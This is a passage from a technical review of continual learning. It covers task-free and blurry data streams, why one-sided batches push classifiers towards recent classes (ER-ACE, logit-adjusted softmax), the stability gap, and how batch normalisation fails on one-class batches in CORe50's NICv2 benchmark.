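Many streams that researchers call task-free still have task boundaries, but these are hidden from the learner. In *Simulating Task-Free Continual Learning Streams From Existing Datasets*, Chrysakis and Moens (2023) objected that earlier work tested task-free methods on distributions that change "only at a few distinct points in time", although the field was supposed to be about continuous change. The practice has continued. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) trains language models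 on a batch stream without task identifiers or marked boundaries, but the data still come as ordered sequences of tasks, such as four text classification datasets in three different orders.

The word "blurry" is also ambiguous. *Rethinking Momentum Knowledge Distillation in Online Continual Learning* (2023) explains that it originally referred to a gradual transition, but uses it for any stream whose boundaries are unknown to the learner.

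Si-Blurry streams still have abrupt task boundaries, although *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?* describes the tasks as shifting gradually. Nothing in the four steps above makes the mixture change gradually within a task. The class shares stay roughly constant until the next task starts, when some disjoint classes disappear for good and others appear for the first time. A small share of the samples on both sides of the boundary is blurry. i-Blurry and global mixing also keep abrupt boundaries. Of these methods, only linear and Gaussian schedules can remove the jump, if the transitions are wide enough.

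Testing a method on several schedules is therefore useful. *Online Boundary-Free Continual Learning by Scheduled Data Prior* (Koh et al., 2023) uses a Gaussian stream, a periodic version of it and the conventional disjoint split.

### The same data with hard and blurred boundaries

Blurred streams should be easier because blurring keeps the old tasks' terms in the expected gradient of a batch, Σₖ αₖ(t) ∇Lₖ, where Lₖ is again the average loss on task k. Sun and colleagues call this implicit rehearsal, because the stream itself supplies some of the old-task examples that a replay buffer would.

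Experiments on CIFAR-100 by Moon and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers varied the percentage of disjoint classes and tested two methods, DualPrompt and their own MVP. Both methods adapt a pretrained image model by training small sets of additional inputs, called prompts, and neither stored past samples in these experiments. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

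| Disjoint classes | DualPrompt, final | MVP, final | DualPrompt, average over stream | MVP, average over stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.31 | 73.83 | 68.85 | 67.86 |
| 50% | 56.82 | 62.59 | 67.07 | 68.10 |
| 100% | 48.68 | 53.40 | 71.45 | 73.35 |

Final accuracy is 20 to 24 points higher when all the classes are blurry than when all are disjoint. This difference is large even though the fully blurry runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 8 to 9 points. However, the fully disjoint stream looks easiest when accuracy is averaged over the stream, because each test covers only the classes that have appeared so far. Early tests on a disjoint stream involve few classes, while a fully blurry stream includes nearly all of them from the start.

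They also varied the blurry sample ratio, but the published figures for MVP at 50% are identical to those for DualPrompt at 30%, including the standard deviations. One set is probably a copying error, so the figures are not reliable evidence of a trend.

Randomising the tasks made little difference to methods that use replay. Moon and colleagues' replay version of MVP scored 84.44% on i-Blurry and 84.42% on Si-Blurry, and CLIB, the replay method from the i-Blurry paper, scored 72.12% and 72.09%. But DualPrompt, which normally assigns one prompt to each task and so depends on knowing which task is which, fell from 64.90% to 56.82%. Moon and colleagues take the declines as evidence that Si-Blurry is more complex, which seems true at least for DualPrompt, but not for learners in general.

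Sun and colleagues' results on Arxiv-CL show how a method that acts at boundaries can fail. They tested a task-free version of Memory Aware Synapses (MAS), which penalizes changes to important weights and updates its record of which weights are important whenever a detector finds a shift in the loss. The table compares its final accuracy with that of plain sequential training and of the best method on each stream.

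| Stream | Plain sequential | Task-free MAS | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard switches | 12.2 | 55.5 | 55.5 (MAS) |
| Boundary-local mixing | 24.8 | 41.7 | 46.5 (replay) |
| Global mixing, 10% | 11.5 | 14.1 | 23.8 (DMSG) |
| Global mixing, 30% | 22.6 | 22.5 | 28.1 (replay) |

(DMSG is a replay method for graphs that selects a varied set of samples and generates additional ones.)

MAS is 43 points better than plain training with hard switches, but no better with 30% global mixing. Sun and colleagues argue that the detector needs a sharp rise in the loss, which boundary-local mixing preserves but global mixing does not. If the detector triggers at the wrong time, the penalty protects the wrong weights. Standard elastic weight consolidation would have a similar problem on the wide Gaussian schedule for cats and dogs, because a transition of 110 batches has no obvious point at which to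 record the weights. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2021) blended the tasks of Split CIFAR-10 linearly and had to leave out MIR and SS-IL because they could not run on such a stream.

However, losing the boundary signal can't be the whole explanation. Ordinary replay never used that signal, yet with the same 100-item buffer it scored 46.5% on Arxiv-CL with boundary-local mixing and only 22.0% with 10% global mixing. Sun and colleagues do not explain this drop, and one would expect implicit rehearsal to raise the score under global mixing.

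A little mixing also does not always help plain training. With 30% global mixing, its final accuracy rose from 28.3% to 79.1% on Reddit-CL but fell from 49.4% to 31.8% on RomanEmpire. A small share of old samples may not be enough. In the 2019 experiment that swapped 10% of the data between CIFAR-10 tasks, a learner with a randomly filled buffer of 500 samples finished with 78.76% accuracy on the last task and 0% on the first.

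The evidence for implicit rehearsal is more consistent when only the width of the Gaussian changes. On CoraFull, raising σ from 3 to 20 increased plain training's average accuracy over the stream from 10.6% to 21.9%. On RomanEmpire, raising σ from 20 to 120 increased it from 36.7% to 49.1%, and the average drop from each task's best accuracy shrank from 36.3 points to 8.0. At that width, the best specialised method scored 49.2%, so it had almost no advantage left over plain training. Che and colleagues found something similar on their randomly mixed stream, where plain fine-tuning of an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 59.59% over 25 chunks and replay averaged 59.35%.

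Sun and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of existing methods comes from the clean division into tasks. Their Arxiv-CL results support this, with the best method's lead over plain training falling from 43.3 points with hard switches to 21.7, 12.3 and 5.5 on the three mixed streams. Their claims about the Gaussian streams are less secure. They compare final accuracy on hard-switch streams with average accuracy on Gaussian ones, and the average will tend to be lower because it includes the early part of the stream, when the model has not yet seen most of the classes. They also write that MAS fell to 23.1% on Arxiv-CL under the Gaussian schedule, but the figure in their results tables is 38.4%, the highest score of any method on that stream.

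## How a one-sided batch pushes a classifier towards recent classes

On a stream with hard switches, a batch often contains only one or two classes. Minimising the loss on such a batch raises the outputs for those classes and lowers the outputs for all the others, so a few updates can make a classifier favour the classes it saw last.

### The gradient of a single sample

Suppose the correct class of a picture is r. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

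−log pᵣ = −zᵣ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The derivative of the second term with respect to an output zₖ is exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is pₖ. The first term adds −1 when k is the correct class and nothing otherwise. The gradient for output k is therefore

- pₖ − 1 if k is the correct class
- pₖ if it is any other class

A step of gradient descent raises the correct output by η(1 − pᵣ) and lowers every other output by ηpₖ, where η is the learning rate and pᵣ and pₖ are the softmax probabilities of the correct class and class k. Softmax probabilities are always positive, so every sample lowers the output of every class except its own. A batch with no samples of a class therefore only lowers that class's output. In a shuffled batch, each class also has samples that raise its output.

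The effect is easiest to see in the biases, the numbers the network adds to its outputs regardless of the input. Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, whose biases start at zero, and the learning rate is 1. Suppose also that the rest of the network favours no class and only the biases change. The table shows the effect of two batches of only A, then one of only B.

| | Bias of A | Bias of B | Bias of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
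|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one batch of A | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| After two batches of A | 1.09 | −0.55 | −0.55 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| After one batch of B | 0.37 | 0.31 | −0.69 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.15 |

After two updates, the classifier gives A a probability of 72% whatever the picture shows. One batch of B then nearly cancels A's lead, because the classifier had given B a low probability and large errors produce large corrections. C's probability has fallen by more than half, although C has never appeared.

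A real network also changes its weights. The gradient for the weights feeding output k is the gradient above multiplied by the picture's features, which are the values in the last hidden layer. These updates lower the outputs for absent classes most on pictures with features similar to this one's.

Replay puts old classes back into the batch, but usually in small numbers. Near the end of a CIFAR-100 stream with ten tasks, a batch of 32 new pictures contains about three from each of the ten current classes. Another 32 pictures from the buffer are spread over almost a hundred classes, so each old class gets about one picture every three batches. In *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax*, plain replay on such a stream assigned about 38% of the test pictures to the ten newest classes, when the correct share was 10%.

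### New classes beside replayed old ones

The imbalance also disturbs the features. *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* examined batches that mix pictures of a new class with replayed pictures of old ones. The network has not yet learned features for the new class, so the new pictures tend to land near or between the clusters of old classes. If the network gives a new picture a 90% probability of being a cat, the gradient strongly lowers the cat output for pictures with similar features, including real cats. Replayed cats that the network already recognises produce only a weak gradient in the other direction.

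In experiments, the features of old classes shifted sharply within a few updates, and accuracy dropped. Plain replay recovered only with a much larger buffer.

Their remedy, ER-ACE (experience replay with asymmetric cross-entropy), uses a different softmax for each half of the batch:

loss = loss(replayed samples, all classes seen so far) + loss(incoming samples, classes in the incoming batch)

With ER-ACE, incoming samples no longer lower the outputs of old classes that are missing from their batch. The network learns to tell new classes from old ones when it later replays the new samples from the buffer. ER-ACE needs only the labels in the batch, so it works without task identifiers or boundaries.

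This protection also stops the network from learning from incoming samples when a batch contains a single class. A softmax over one class always gives a probability of 1, so the loss is zero. In the example above, the biases would all stay at zero, but the network would learn nothing about A until its samples were replayed.

The table gives final accuracy (%) on Split CIFAR-10, with ten incoming and ten replayed pictures per update. Augmentation means training on randomly altered copies of the pictures.

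| Stored pictures per class | Plain replay | ER-ACE | Plain replay, augmented | ER-ACE, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.7 | 35.6 | 28.4 | 35.1 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 42.6 | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| 100 | 38.7 | 52.2 | 49.4 | 53.7 |

ER-ACE beats plain replay by 14 to 16 points without augmentation but by only 3 to 7 with it. The lead shrinks because augmentation hardly changes ER-ACE but helps plain replay a lot, probably by keeping the network from overfitting the few stored pictures. The lead with augmentation is the fairer estimate of what the new loss adds.

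ER-ACE also scored 25.8% on Split CIFAR-100, compared with 19.8% for both plain replay and a single shuffled pass. However, replay roughly doubles the computation per incoming picture. A shuffled baseline with similar computation reached 28.3%, so the ordered stream still lowered accuracy.

ER-ACE also outperforms plain replay when tasks change gradually. When the researchers blended the CIFAR-10 tasks linearly and stored 100 pictures per class, ER-ACE scored 50.2% and plain replay scored 42.7%.

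### Correcting for class proportions

ER-ACE removes some classes from the incoming loss altogether. Logit-adjusted softmax keeps them but corrects for how common each class currently is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class k given a picture x is proportional to P(x | k) × πₖ, where πₖ is the current proportion of class k. Recent classes have a high πₖ only because of where the stream happens to be. The method therefore adds the logarithm of πₖ to each output during training:

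loss = −log [ exp(zᵣ + τ log πᵣ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ + τ log πₖ) ]

The parameter τ controls the strength of the correction and is normally 1. At test time the classifier uses the unadjusted outputs zₖ. These do not need to reflect the class proportions, because the term added during training accounts for them.

Suppose a batch is 80% A, 10% B and 10% C after replay, and the biases are again zero. Ordinary softmax gives each class a probability of one third, so one update raises A's bias by 0.47 and lowers the other two by 0.23 each. The adjusted softmax predicts 80%, 10% and 10%, which matches the batch, so the biases don't change.

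Estimating πₖ requires no task labels. The learner counts how often each label occurred in the last few training batches, including replayed samples, and divides by the total number of samples. By default it uses only the current batch. On CIFAR-100 with 2,000 stored images, this crude estimate gave a final accuracy of 27.0%, compared with 22.1% for proportions calculated from the current stream distribution and the whole memory. The correction evidently has to match what the network is training on at the time.

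Plain replay and ER-ACE are roughly the two extremes of this method. Setting τ to zero gives ordinary softmax, which reached 19.4% accuracy on the same stream and lost an average of 29.1 points on old tasks. A variant that approximates a very large τ, and so behaves much like ER-ACE, lost only 2.7 points but reached just 22.7% because it had learned too little about the new classes. The normal setting lost 10.7 points and had the highest accuracy.

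The next table compares final accuracy (%) when 2,000 pictures are stored, or 20,000 for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. The blurred stream is the i-Blurry version of CIFAR-100 described earlier.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, blurred | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 50.3 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| ER-ACE | 51.2 | 25.0 | 18.3 | 33.4 |
| Logit-adjusted softmax | 60.5 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 39.3 |

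The closest competitor on the unblurred CIFAR streams was ER-CBA, which trains an extra module to correct the bias. It scored 56.3% and 26.0%. ER-ACE was no better than plain replay on the blurred stream, possibly because the incoming batches there already mix many classes in unequal numbers, and ER-ACE doesn't correct for that imbalance.

The theory behind logit adjustment assumes that each class's appearance stays the same. When the researchers tested a stream where appearances also changed, they added distillation, which required task boundaries. Logit adjustment is also meant to equalize accuracy across classes. If the classes in recent batches are the most likely to come next, some preference for them is correct, and removing it could lower accuracy on the next samples.

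### The stability gap

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested networks after every update and found that accuracy on old tasks dropped sharply after a switch to a new task, then partly or fully recovered. They called this the stability gap. Testing only at the end of each task can miss the worst of the drop.

One of their experiments divided the hundred classes of Mini-ImageNet into twenty tasks and used replay with 10,000 stored images. The final accuracy was 32.9%, but the lowest accuracy on each earlier task since the network learned it averaged only 0.5%. Testing only every thousand updates raised that average to 3.6%, because it missed some of the deepest drops.

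The gap also appears when the network sees each new sample only once. On a single pass through Split CIFAR-10, replay ended with 41.8% accuracy, although accuracy on every task had fallen to zero at least once. On Split MNIST, accuracy fell by nearly 40 points within ten updates, while the usual end-of-task comparison showed only 5 points of forgetting. Anyone using the model during training would have experienced these drops in accuracy.

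De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the gradient into a part that learns the new task and a part that protects the old ones. At the switch, the protective part is close to zero. If the network gives a replayed picture's correct class a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that output is only −0.01, compared with −0.99 for a new class with a probability of 0.01. The first updates therefore depend almost entirely on the new samples. As the loss on old samples rises, their gradients grow and the network relearns what it had forgotten.

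The same argument applies to other remedies. The gradient of elastic weight consolidation's penalty is λFᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ), which is zero until the weights move. Distillation's gradient is also zero at the switch, because the network and its frozen copy are still identical. Both methods showed the gap in experiments. The replay method GEM, which alters updates that would raise the loss on stored samples, fits the explanation less well. It had sizeable protective gradients at the switches, yet its gap was larger than plain replay's.

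Missing classes cannot be the only cause of the gap. De Lange and colleagues also trained on three tasks that each contained all ten MNIST digits, rotated further each time. Increasing the rotation between tasks from 10 to 80 degrees lowered final accuracy by 6.6 points, but the average lowest accuracy fell from 94.3% to 69.2%. The change in the images was therefore enough to produce a gap. Storing every past sample of Split MNIST made the gap smaller but did not remove it.

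### The output layer and the optimiser

Much of the stability gap on class-incremental streams comes from the output layer. *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues, 2024) compares this layer with a nearest-mean classifier, which assigns a picture to the class whose average features are closest. The nearest-mean classifier uses the same features but has no output weights or biases that a one-sided batch could push towards recent classes.

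On CIFAR-100 split into five tasks, old tasks temporarily lost 54% of their previous accuracy with the ordinary output layer, 24% with class averages computed from the buffer and the current task, and 14% with class averages computed from all past training data. Łapacz and colleagues tested only once per pass through a task's data, so these figures may miss shorter drops.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. In *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025) gave the network all the data from every task so far, so a limited buffer cannot be the cause. The table gives final accuracy (%) and the average of the lowest accuracies on earlier tasks.

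| Optimiser | Split MNIST, final | Split MNIST, lowest | Split CIFAR-10, final | Split CIFAR-10, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 99.0 | 72.5 | 89.4 | 52.8 |
| Adam | 99.1 | 71.0 | 90.3 | 63.5 |
| Plain gradient descent | 99.0 | 95.9 | 89.5 | 68.7 |
| Gain modulation | 99.0 | 97.6 | 90.6 | 79.5 |

Momentum adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. At the common setting of 0.9, a steady gradient eventually produces steps ten times as large as they would be without momentum. Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues argue that this makes the network overshoot after a switch. Their method temporarily scales up the network's weights when its predictions become uncertain, which requires no boundary signal. It clearly helped on Split CIFAR-10, but on rotated digits, plain gradient descent had an equally small gap.

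Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found the gap in agents that learned three versions of a simple balancing task, again with full access to earlier versions. They also tested networks whose weights lay on a straight line between the solutions before and after a switch between versions. For two of the four algorithms, performance on the first version stayed nearly level along this line. During training, the optimiser had taken a different path, along which performance dropped.

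### Keeping the first updates small

If the damage happens in the first updates after a switch, limiting those updates should help. In *STABLE*, Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026) pull the weights back towards the previous task's solution. The pull strengthens when the weights move beyond a set distance and weakens when they come back within it. In one experiment, they trained small add-on modules in a pretrained image network on 100 tasks of two classes each. Final accuracy was 0.66% with Adam and 73.12% with STABLE, compared with 79.85% for joint training.

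That experiment used a form of nearest-mean classifier, so an ordinary output layer cannot explain the collapse with Adam. Drifting features can evidently do as much damage when there are enough switches. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to Adam, which carries information about the previous task's gradients into the next task. But Pusch and colleagues found a gap whether or not they reset the optimiser at each switch, so this cannot be the only cause.

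Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, instead phase in the new task by training on (1 − α) × old loss + α × new loss and raising α steadily from 0 to 1. A linearly blended stream produces the same mixture, but here the learner creates it from stored data. A version of the method for replay substantially reduced the drop on Split CIFAR-10, which supports the idea that gradual change disrupts a network less than a hidden hard switch does.

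Both methods are difficult to use on a data-incremental stream, because STABLE has to save the weights at the end of each task and loss smoothing has to know when to start. *From Generic to Dedicated* (Wu, Wang and Lin, 2026) proposes an optimiser called SPIN that needs neither signal. It keeps a fast-changing set of weights and a slow-moving average of them, and computes each gradient at a point between the two. The paper reports that replacing the ordinary optimiser with SPIN improved performance in several single-pass methods, including some that store no samples. Wu and colleagues also found that the difference between the two sets of weights changed smoothly around task switches, though this alone does not show that accuracy on old classes stayed steady.

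## What small batches contain and how to control it

The number of classes in a batch depends on the order of the stream as well as on the batch size. Suppose K classes are currently active and equally common. A batch of b random samples misses any given class with probability (1 − 1/K)ᵇ, so the expected number of distinct classes in it is

K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)ᵇ]

A batch of 10 examples from a shuffled stream of 100 classes contains about 9.6 classes on average. If only five classes are active, it contains about 4.5. Increasing the batch to 100 examples raises these averages to 63 and 5, so a larger batch can't make up for a stream with few active classes.

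Batch composition can also ruin ordinary training. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) compared ways of arranging heart recordings into batches. Sorting them by loss failed badly because it in effect sorted them by class: the most common class, with 77% of the recordings, had a consistently low loss.

### CORe50 and NICv2

CORe50 contains 164,866 video frames of 50 household objects from ten categories. Each object appears in 11 videos of about 300 frames each, which differ in lighting, background and pose. Eight are for training and three for testing. *Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* (Lomonaco, Maltoni and Pellegrini, 2019) treats each object as a class and tests whether a network can learn from small batches of these frames without storing old images.

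They distinguish streams by what the later chunks add. A chunk of new instances shows known objects under new conditions, while a chunk of new classes shows only objects that the learner has never seen. Lomonaco and colleagues consider a mixture of the two the most natural setting for a robot. An earlier CORe50 protocol already mixed them, but almost all the classes appeared within its first 10 to 15 chunks out of 79. Their new protocol, NICv2, spreads out the first appearances:

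1. The first chunk gets one video of one object from each category.
2. For each of the other 40 objects, the generator picks a random earliest position in the stream. An upper limit on this position leaves room for all of the object's videos.
3. The generator puts each training video of the object into a random chunk from that position onwards, as long as the chunk is not full.

NICv2 has three versions. All of them start with 3,000 images of ten classes and contain about 120,000 training images in total.

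| Version | Chunks | Classes per later chunk | Images per later chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICv2-79 | 79 | 5 | 1,500 |
| NICv2-196 | 196 | 2 | 600 |
| NICv2-391 | 391 | 1 | 300 |

In NICv2-391, each later chunk is a single 15-second video, and its 300 frames carry much less information than 300 independent images. If every pair among b samples has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²[1 + (b − 1)ρ]/b, where σ² is the variance of one sample. With ρ = 0.5, 300 frames would estimate an average about as precisely as two independent frames.

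Lomonaco and colleagues call the chunks training batches, but each one is a horizon in the sense used earlier. The learner can shuffle it and train on it several times in mini-batches of 128. The learner gets no task identifier, but it receives the chunk boundaries, which in NICv2-391 are also boundaries between videos. This is reasonable if a person shows a robot one object at a time, but a continuous camera feed would not mark such boundaries.

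### CWR* and AR1*

Lomonaco and colleagues proposed two methods. CWR* keeps two sets of output weights, a stored set for making predictions and a working set for training. Before each chunk, it copies the stored weights of the classes in that chunk into the working set and sets the rest to zero. After training, it merges the two sets for those classes only:

stored ← [w × stored + (working − average)] / (w + 1), with w = √(past images / current images)

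The average covers all the working weights. If the learner has seen 1,200 images of a mug and now gets 300 more, w is 2, so the old weights count for two thirds of the result. Without the square root they would count for four fifths, and late videos would have little influence. Classes missing from the chunk keep their stored weights, which protects them from the softmax bias towards recent classes.

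CWR* freezes every layer except the last after the first chunk. AR1* continues to train the whole network but slows down the weights that mattered most for earlier chunks:

θₖ ← θₖ − η(1 − Fₖ/F_max) gₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient for weight k, Fₖ is the weight's estimated importance, and F_max is the highest importance allowed. A weight whose importance reaches F_max stops changing.

The experiments used MobileNet, a small image network already trained on ImageNet, and averaged ten runs with the chunks in different orders. AR1* reached 55–65%, depending on the version. Cumulative training, which retrains the network on all the data so far, reached about 85%, but took 2,826 minutes on NICv2-391, against 40 for AR1*. Plain training, elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting did fairly well with 79 chunks, much worse with 196, and failed to learn with 391 one-class chunks. Lomonaco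 and colleagues chose each method's settings on one run and kept them for all three versions, so better tuning might have reduced the decline.

AR1*'s lead over CWR* shrank as the data was split into smaller chunks, and it disappeared at 391 chunks. At that point, training the deeper layers no longer helped, possibly because the updates mostly fitted the latest video.

### Why batch normalisation fails on one-class batches

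The first attempts on NICv2-391 went much worse. Even with AR1*, accuracy rose from 13% to 15% and never exceeded 16–17%. The test covers all 50 objects, so a network that perfectly recognised only the ten in the first chunk would have scored 20%. Lomonaco and colleagues first blamed the lack of negative examples, since a mini-batch with a single class contains no images of other classes. But accuracy improved greatly when they replaced the network's batch normalisation layers.

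Batch normalisation rescales each feature inside the network using the other samples in the mini-batch. If a feature has mean m and standard deviation s over the mini-batch, the layer turns a value x into

x̂ = (x − m)/s

and passes on γx̂ + β, where γ and β are learned. (Programs also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A prediction shouldn't depend on which other pictures happen to be tested alongside it, so at test time the layer uses moving averages μ and σ instead. The mean, for example, follows μ ← μ + α(m − μ), with α often set to 0.1.

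Suppose a feature averages 6 for mugs and 2 for balls, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. A mini-batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. The table shows what happens to an average mug and an average ball.

| Situation | Mug | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Training on mixed mini-batches | 0.89 | −0.89 |
| Training on one-class mini-batches | 0 | 0 |
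| Testing after a long run of balls | 4 | 0 |

With one-class mini-batches, normalisation removes the difference between classes that the network needs to learn. A separate problem arises at test time, when normalisation uses the moving average. With α at 0.1, only 0.5% of the earlier average is left after 50 mini-batches of balls. The mug is then normalised to 4, although the later layers learned from mugs centred on 0.

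Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing Batch Normalization in Class Incremental Learning*, isolated the test-time problem by running 100 mini-batches from the last task through a trained network and updating only the moving averages. The predictions became heavily biased even though the weights had not changed. Pham, Liu and Hoi (2022), in *Continual Normalization*, trained a network on five Permuted MNIST tasks, then recomputed the averages from all the training data. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 75.9% with the same weights.

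### How batch renormalisation repairs it

Using the moving averages during training as well might seem the obvious solution. According to Ioffe (2017), in *Batch Renormalization*, this makes training unstable, because the weights can grow without limit while normalisation cancels the effect on the loss. Batch renormalisation still computes m and s from the mini-batch but adds a correction:

x̂ = r(x − m)/s + d, with r = s/σ and d = (m − μ)/σ

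Substituting r and d gives (x − μ)/σ, which is what the layer computes at test time. The gradient calculation treats r and d as constants but still accounts for how m and s depend on the mini-batch, and this prevents the instability.

If the moving averages come from a mixed first chunk, μ is 4 and σ is 2.24. A mini-batch of mugs then gives r = 0.45 and d = 0.89, so the average mug is normalized to 0.89, as it would be in a mixed mini-batch.

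The method limits r to between 1/r_max and r_max, and d to between −d_max and d_max. Setting r_max to 1 and d_max to 0 gives ordinary batch normalisation. For NICv2-391, Lomonaco and colleagues set r_max to 1.5 and d_max to 2.5. They also made the moving averages update extremely slowly after the first chunk, keeping 99.99% of the old value at each step, so the original averages would still have roughly two thirds of the weight at the end of the stream.

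Ioffe tested the effects of size and composition separately, using an image classifier trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. To change only the size, he normalised groups of 4 images but still computed each gradient from 1,600. To change the composition, he kept groups of 32 but filled them with pairs of images that had the same label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Images normalised together | Batch normalisation | Batch renormalisation |
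|---|---|---|
| 32 at random | 78.3 | 78.5 |
| 4 at random | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| 32 in 16 same-label pairs | 67 | 78.5 |

Pairing the labels lowered accuracy more than cutting the group to an eighth of its size, and renormalisation recovered all of the loss from pairing. Splitting each group to put the two images of a pair in different halves also raised accuracy with ordinary batch normalisation to 77.4%, although each half had only 16 images. Renormalisation recovered only about half of the loss from small groups, since the mean and standard deviation of four images are still noisy.

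Even smaller batches can severely reduce accuracy. In *Geometry, Not Statistics* (2026), a network with batch normalisation scored 82.15% on shuffled CIFAR-100 with batches of 512, 67.90% with batches of 8, and 1.10% with single images, about the same as guessing. A poor result with tiny batches on a changing stream may therefore be due to the batch size alone.

Normalisation was only one of the obstacles on NICv2-391. Lomonaco and colleagues gave every method in the main comparison batch renormalisation, but plain training, elastic weight consolidation and Learning without Forgetting still failed on one-class chunks. The missing negative examples probably also mattered, and CWR* and AR1* avoided this failure because they protect the output weights of absent classes.

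### Networks that do not normalise across the batch

Many current networks avoid the normalisation problem by normalising each sample independently of the rest of the batch, in both training and testing. Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation over all the features of a sample, group normalisation over groups of features, and instance normalisation over each feature map. Most recent prompt methods build on vision transformers, which normally use layer normalisation. Convolutional networks can use group normalisation.

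Group normalisation worked better than batch normalisation in *Memory Storyboard* (2025), which trained networks without labels on a stream of head-camera video. On a later image classification test, all four methods tested scored 37–40% with group normalisation and 33–34% with batch normalisation.

Replay narrows or reverses this advantage because it puts old classes back into the batch. With replay on Split CIFAR-100, Pham and colleagues got 65.0% with batch normalisation, 63.4% with group normalisation and 55.9% with none. The network with group normalisation forgot less but also learned each task less well. Their own method, continual normalisation, applies group normalisation and then batch normalisation, and reached 67.5%. In *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026), however, adding continual normalisation to pretrained networks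 raised the score from 43.4 to 50.2 without a memory but lowered it from 58.3 to 56.8 with one.

Balancing the classes in a batch does not always help batch normalisation. Zhou and colleagues added copies of the replayed pictures until old and new classes were about equally common, then scaled down the loss on the copies to compensate. This left normalisation as the only difference from plain replay, and accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 fell from 61.6% to 56.4%. The old pictures dominated the mean and standard deviation, so the layer normalised the new ones poorly and the network was slower to learn features for them. Normalising the new and replayed pictures separately raised accuracy to 66.8%.

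Another option is to average the statistics of all batches equally, so that recent ones no longer dominate. This may not improve performance, because the older statistics were computed with network weights that have since changed (*Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning*, 2023).

### Separating size, classes and the number of chunks

NICv2 doesn't show why smaller chunks are harder, because its 391-chunk version has more chunks than the 79-chunk version, and each is smaller and contains fewer classes. The limits on r and d also differ. But Lomonaco and colleagues kept the total amount of data, the mini-batch size and the number of passes the same, so AR1* made roughly 3,700 updates after the first chunk in each version.

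The number of classes is the easier property to isolate. An experimenter could build each 1,200-image chunk from four CORe50 videos, showing either one object four times or four objects once each, and keep the size and number of chunks the same. But new objects could arrive up to four times as fast in the four-object version, so the experimenter should decide in advance which chunk introduces each object and use the same list for both versions.

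Changing only the chunk size is harder, because dividing a fixed amount of data into smaller chunks also produces more chunks. An experiment could keep the order of the stream and change only how much of it the learner receives at once. One learner could receive four videos of a mug as a single chunk of 1,200 images, and another as four consecutive chunks of 300. Both would receive the same images with the same number of class changes, but only the first could shuffle all four videos together. With CWR*, the second learner would also merge its weights four times as often, so a simpler method would better isolate the effect of chunk size.

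Researchers can also use CORe50 to measure how much the similarity of neighbouring frames matters. *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2019) describes four orders for the same frames: fully shuffled, shuffled within each class, arranged by video, and arranged by video within each class. Comparing the two class-by-class orders isolates the effect of keeping similar frames together. In *REMIND Your Neural Network to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Hayes, Kafle and colleagues (2019) gave every method the samples in the same order because methods can be sensitive to order. It is best to repeat each comparison over several orders, using the same orders for every condition.

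Replay adds another variable, the ratio of new to stored samples. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a batch of N samples as αN stored ones and (1 − α)N new ones. One pass over n new samples then takes n/[(1 − α)N] updates, so raising α with N fixed also increases the number of updates.

This affects comparisons between replay and other methods on NICv2-391. In *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning*, Pellegrini, Graffieti and colleagues (2019) stored 1,500 images, about 1.3% of the training data, and reached 77.3% accuracy. Each mini-batch of 128 contained 21 new images and 107 stored ones. If the memory covers all 50 classes evenly, the stored images in a mini-batch include about 44 of them, compared with a single class without replay. With only 21 new images per update, one pass over a video also takes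 about 14 updates instead of two or three, so a fair control without replay would need about 14 as well.

Fixing the number of new samples creates a different problem, because adding replayed samples also increases the batch size and the amount of computation. Hayes and Kanan (2021), in *Selective Replay Enhances Learning in Online Continual Analogical Reasoning*, trained a network on visual puzzles with one new sample and 8, 16, 32 or 64 replayed ones per update. Scores rose with each increase in replay, but training with 64 replayed samples took 1.9 times as long as with 32.

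### What recent experiments have held fixed

Some recent work applies one or two of these controls. *TASTE* (Bhatnagar, Peccia and Bringmann, 2026) varied the batch size in single-pass replay while keeping a one-to-one ratio of new to stored samples and scaling the learning rate with the batch size. On class-incremental Split CIFAR-10, the score was 36.1% with a total batch size of 4 and 34.5% with 20, a difference within the variation between runs. Scores fell by up to 12 points with a batch size of 128 and up to 21 points with 512.

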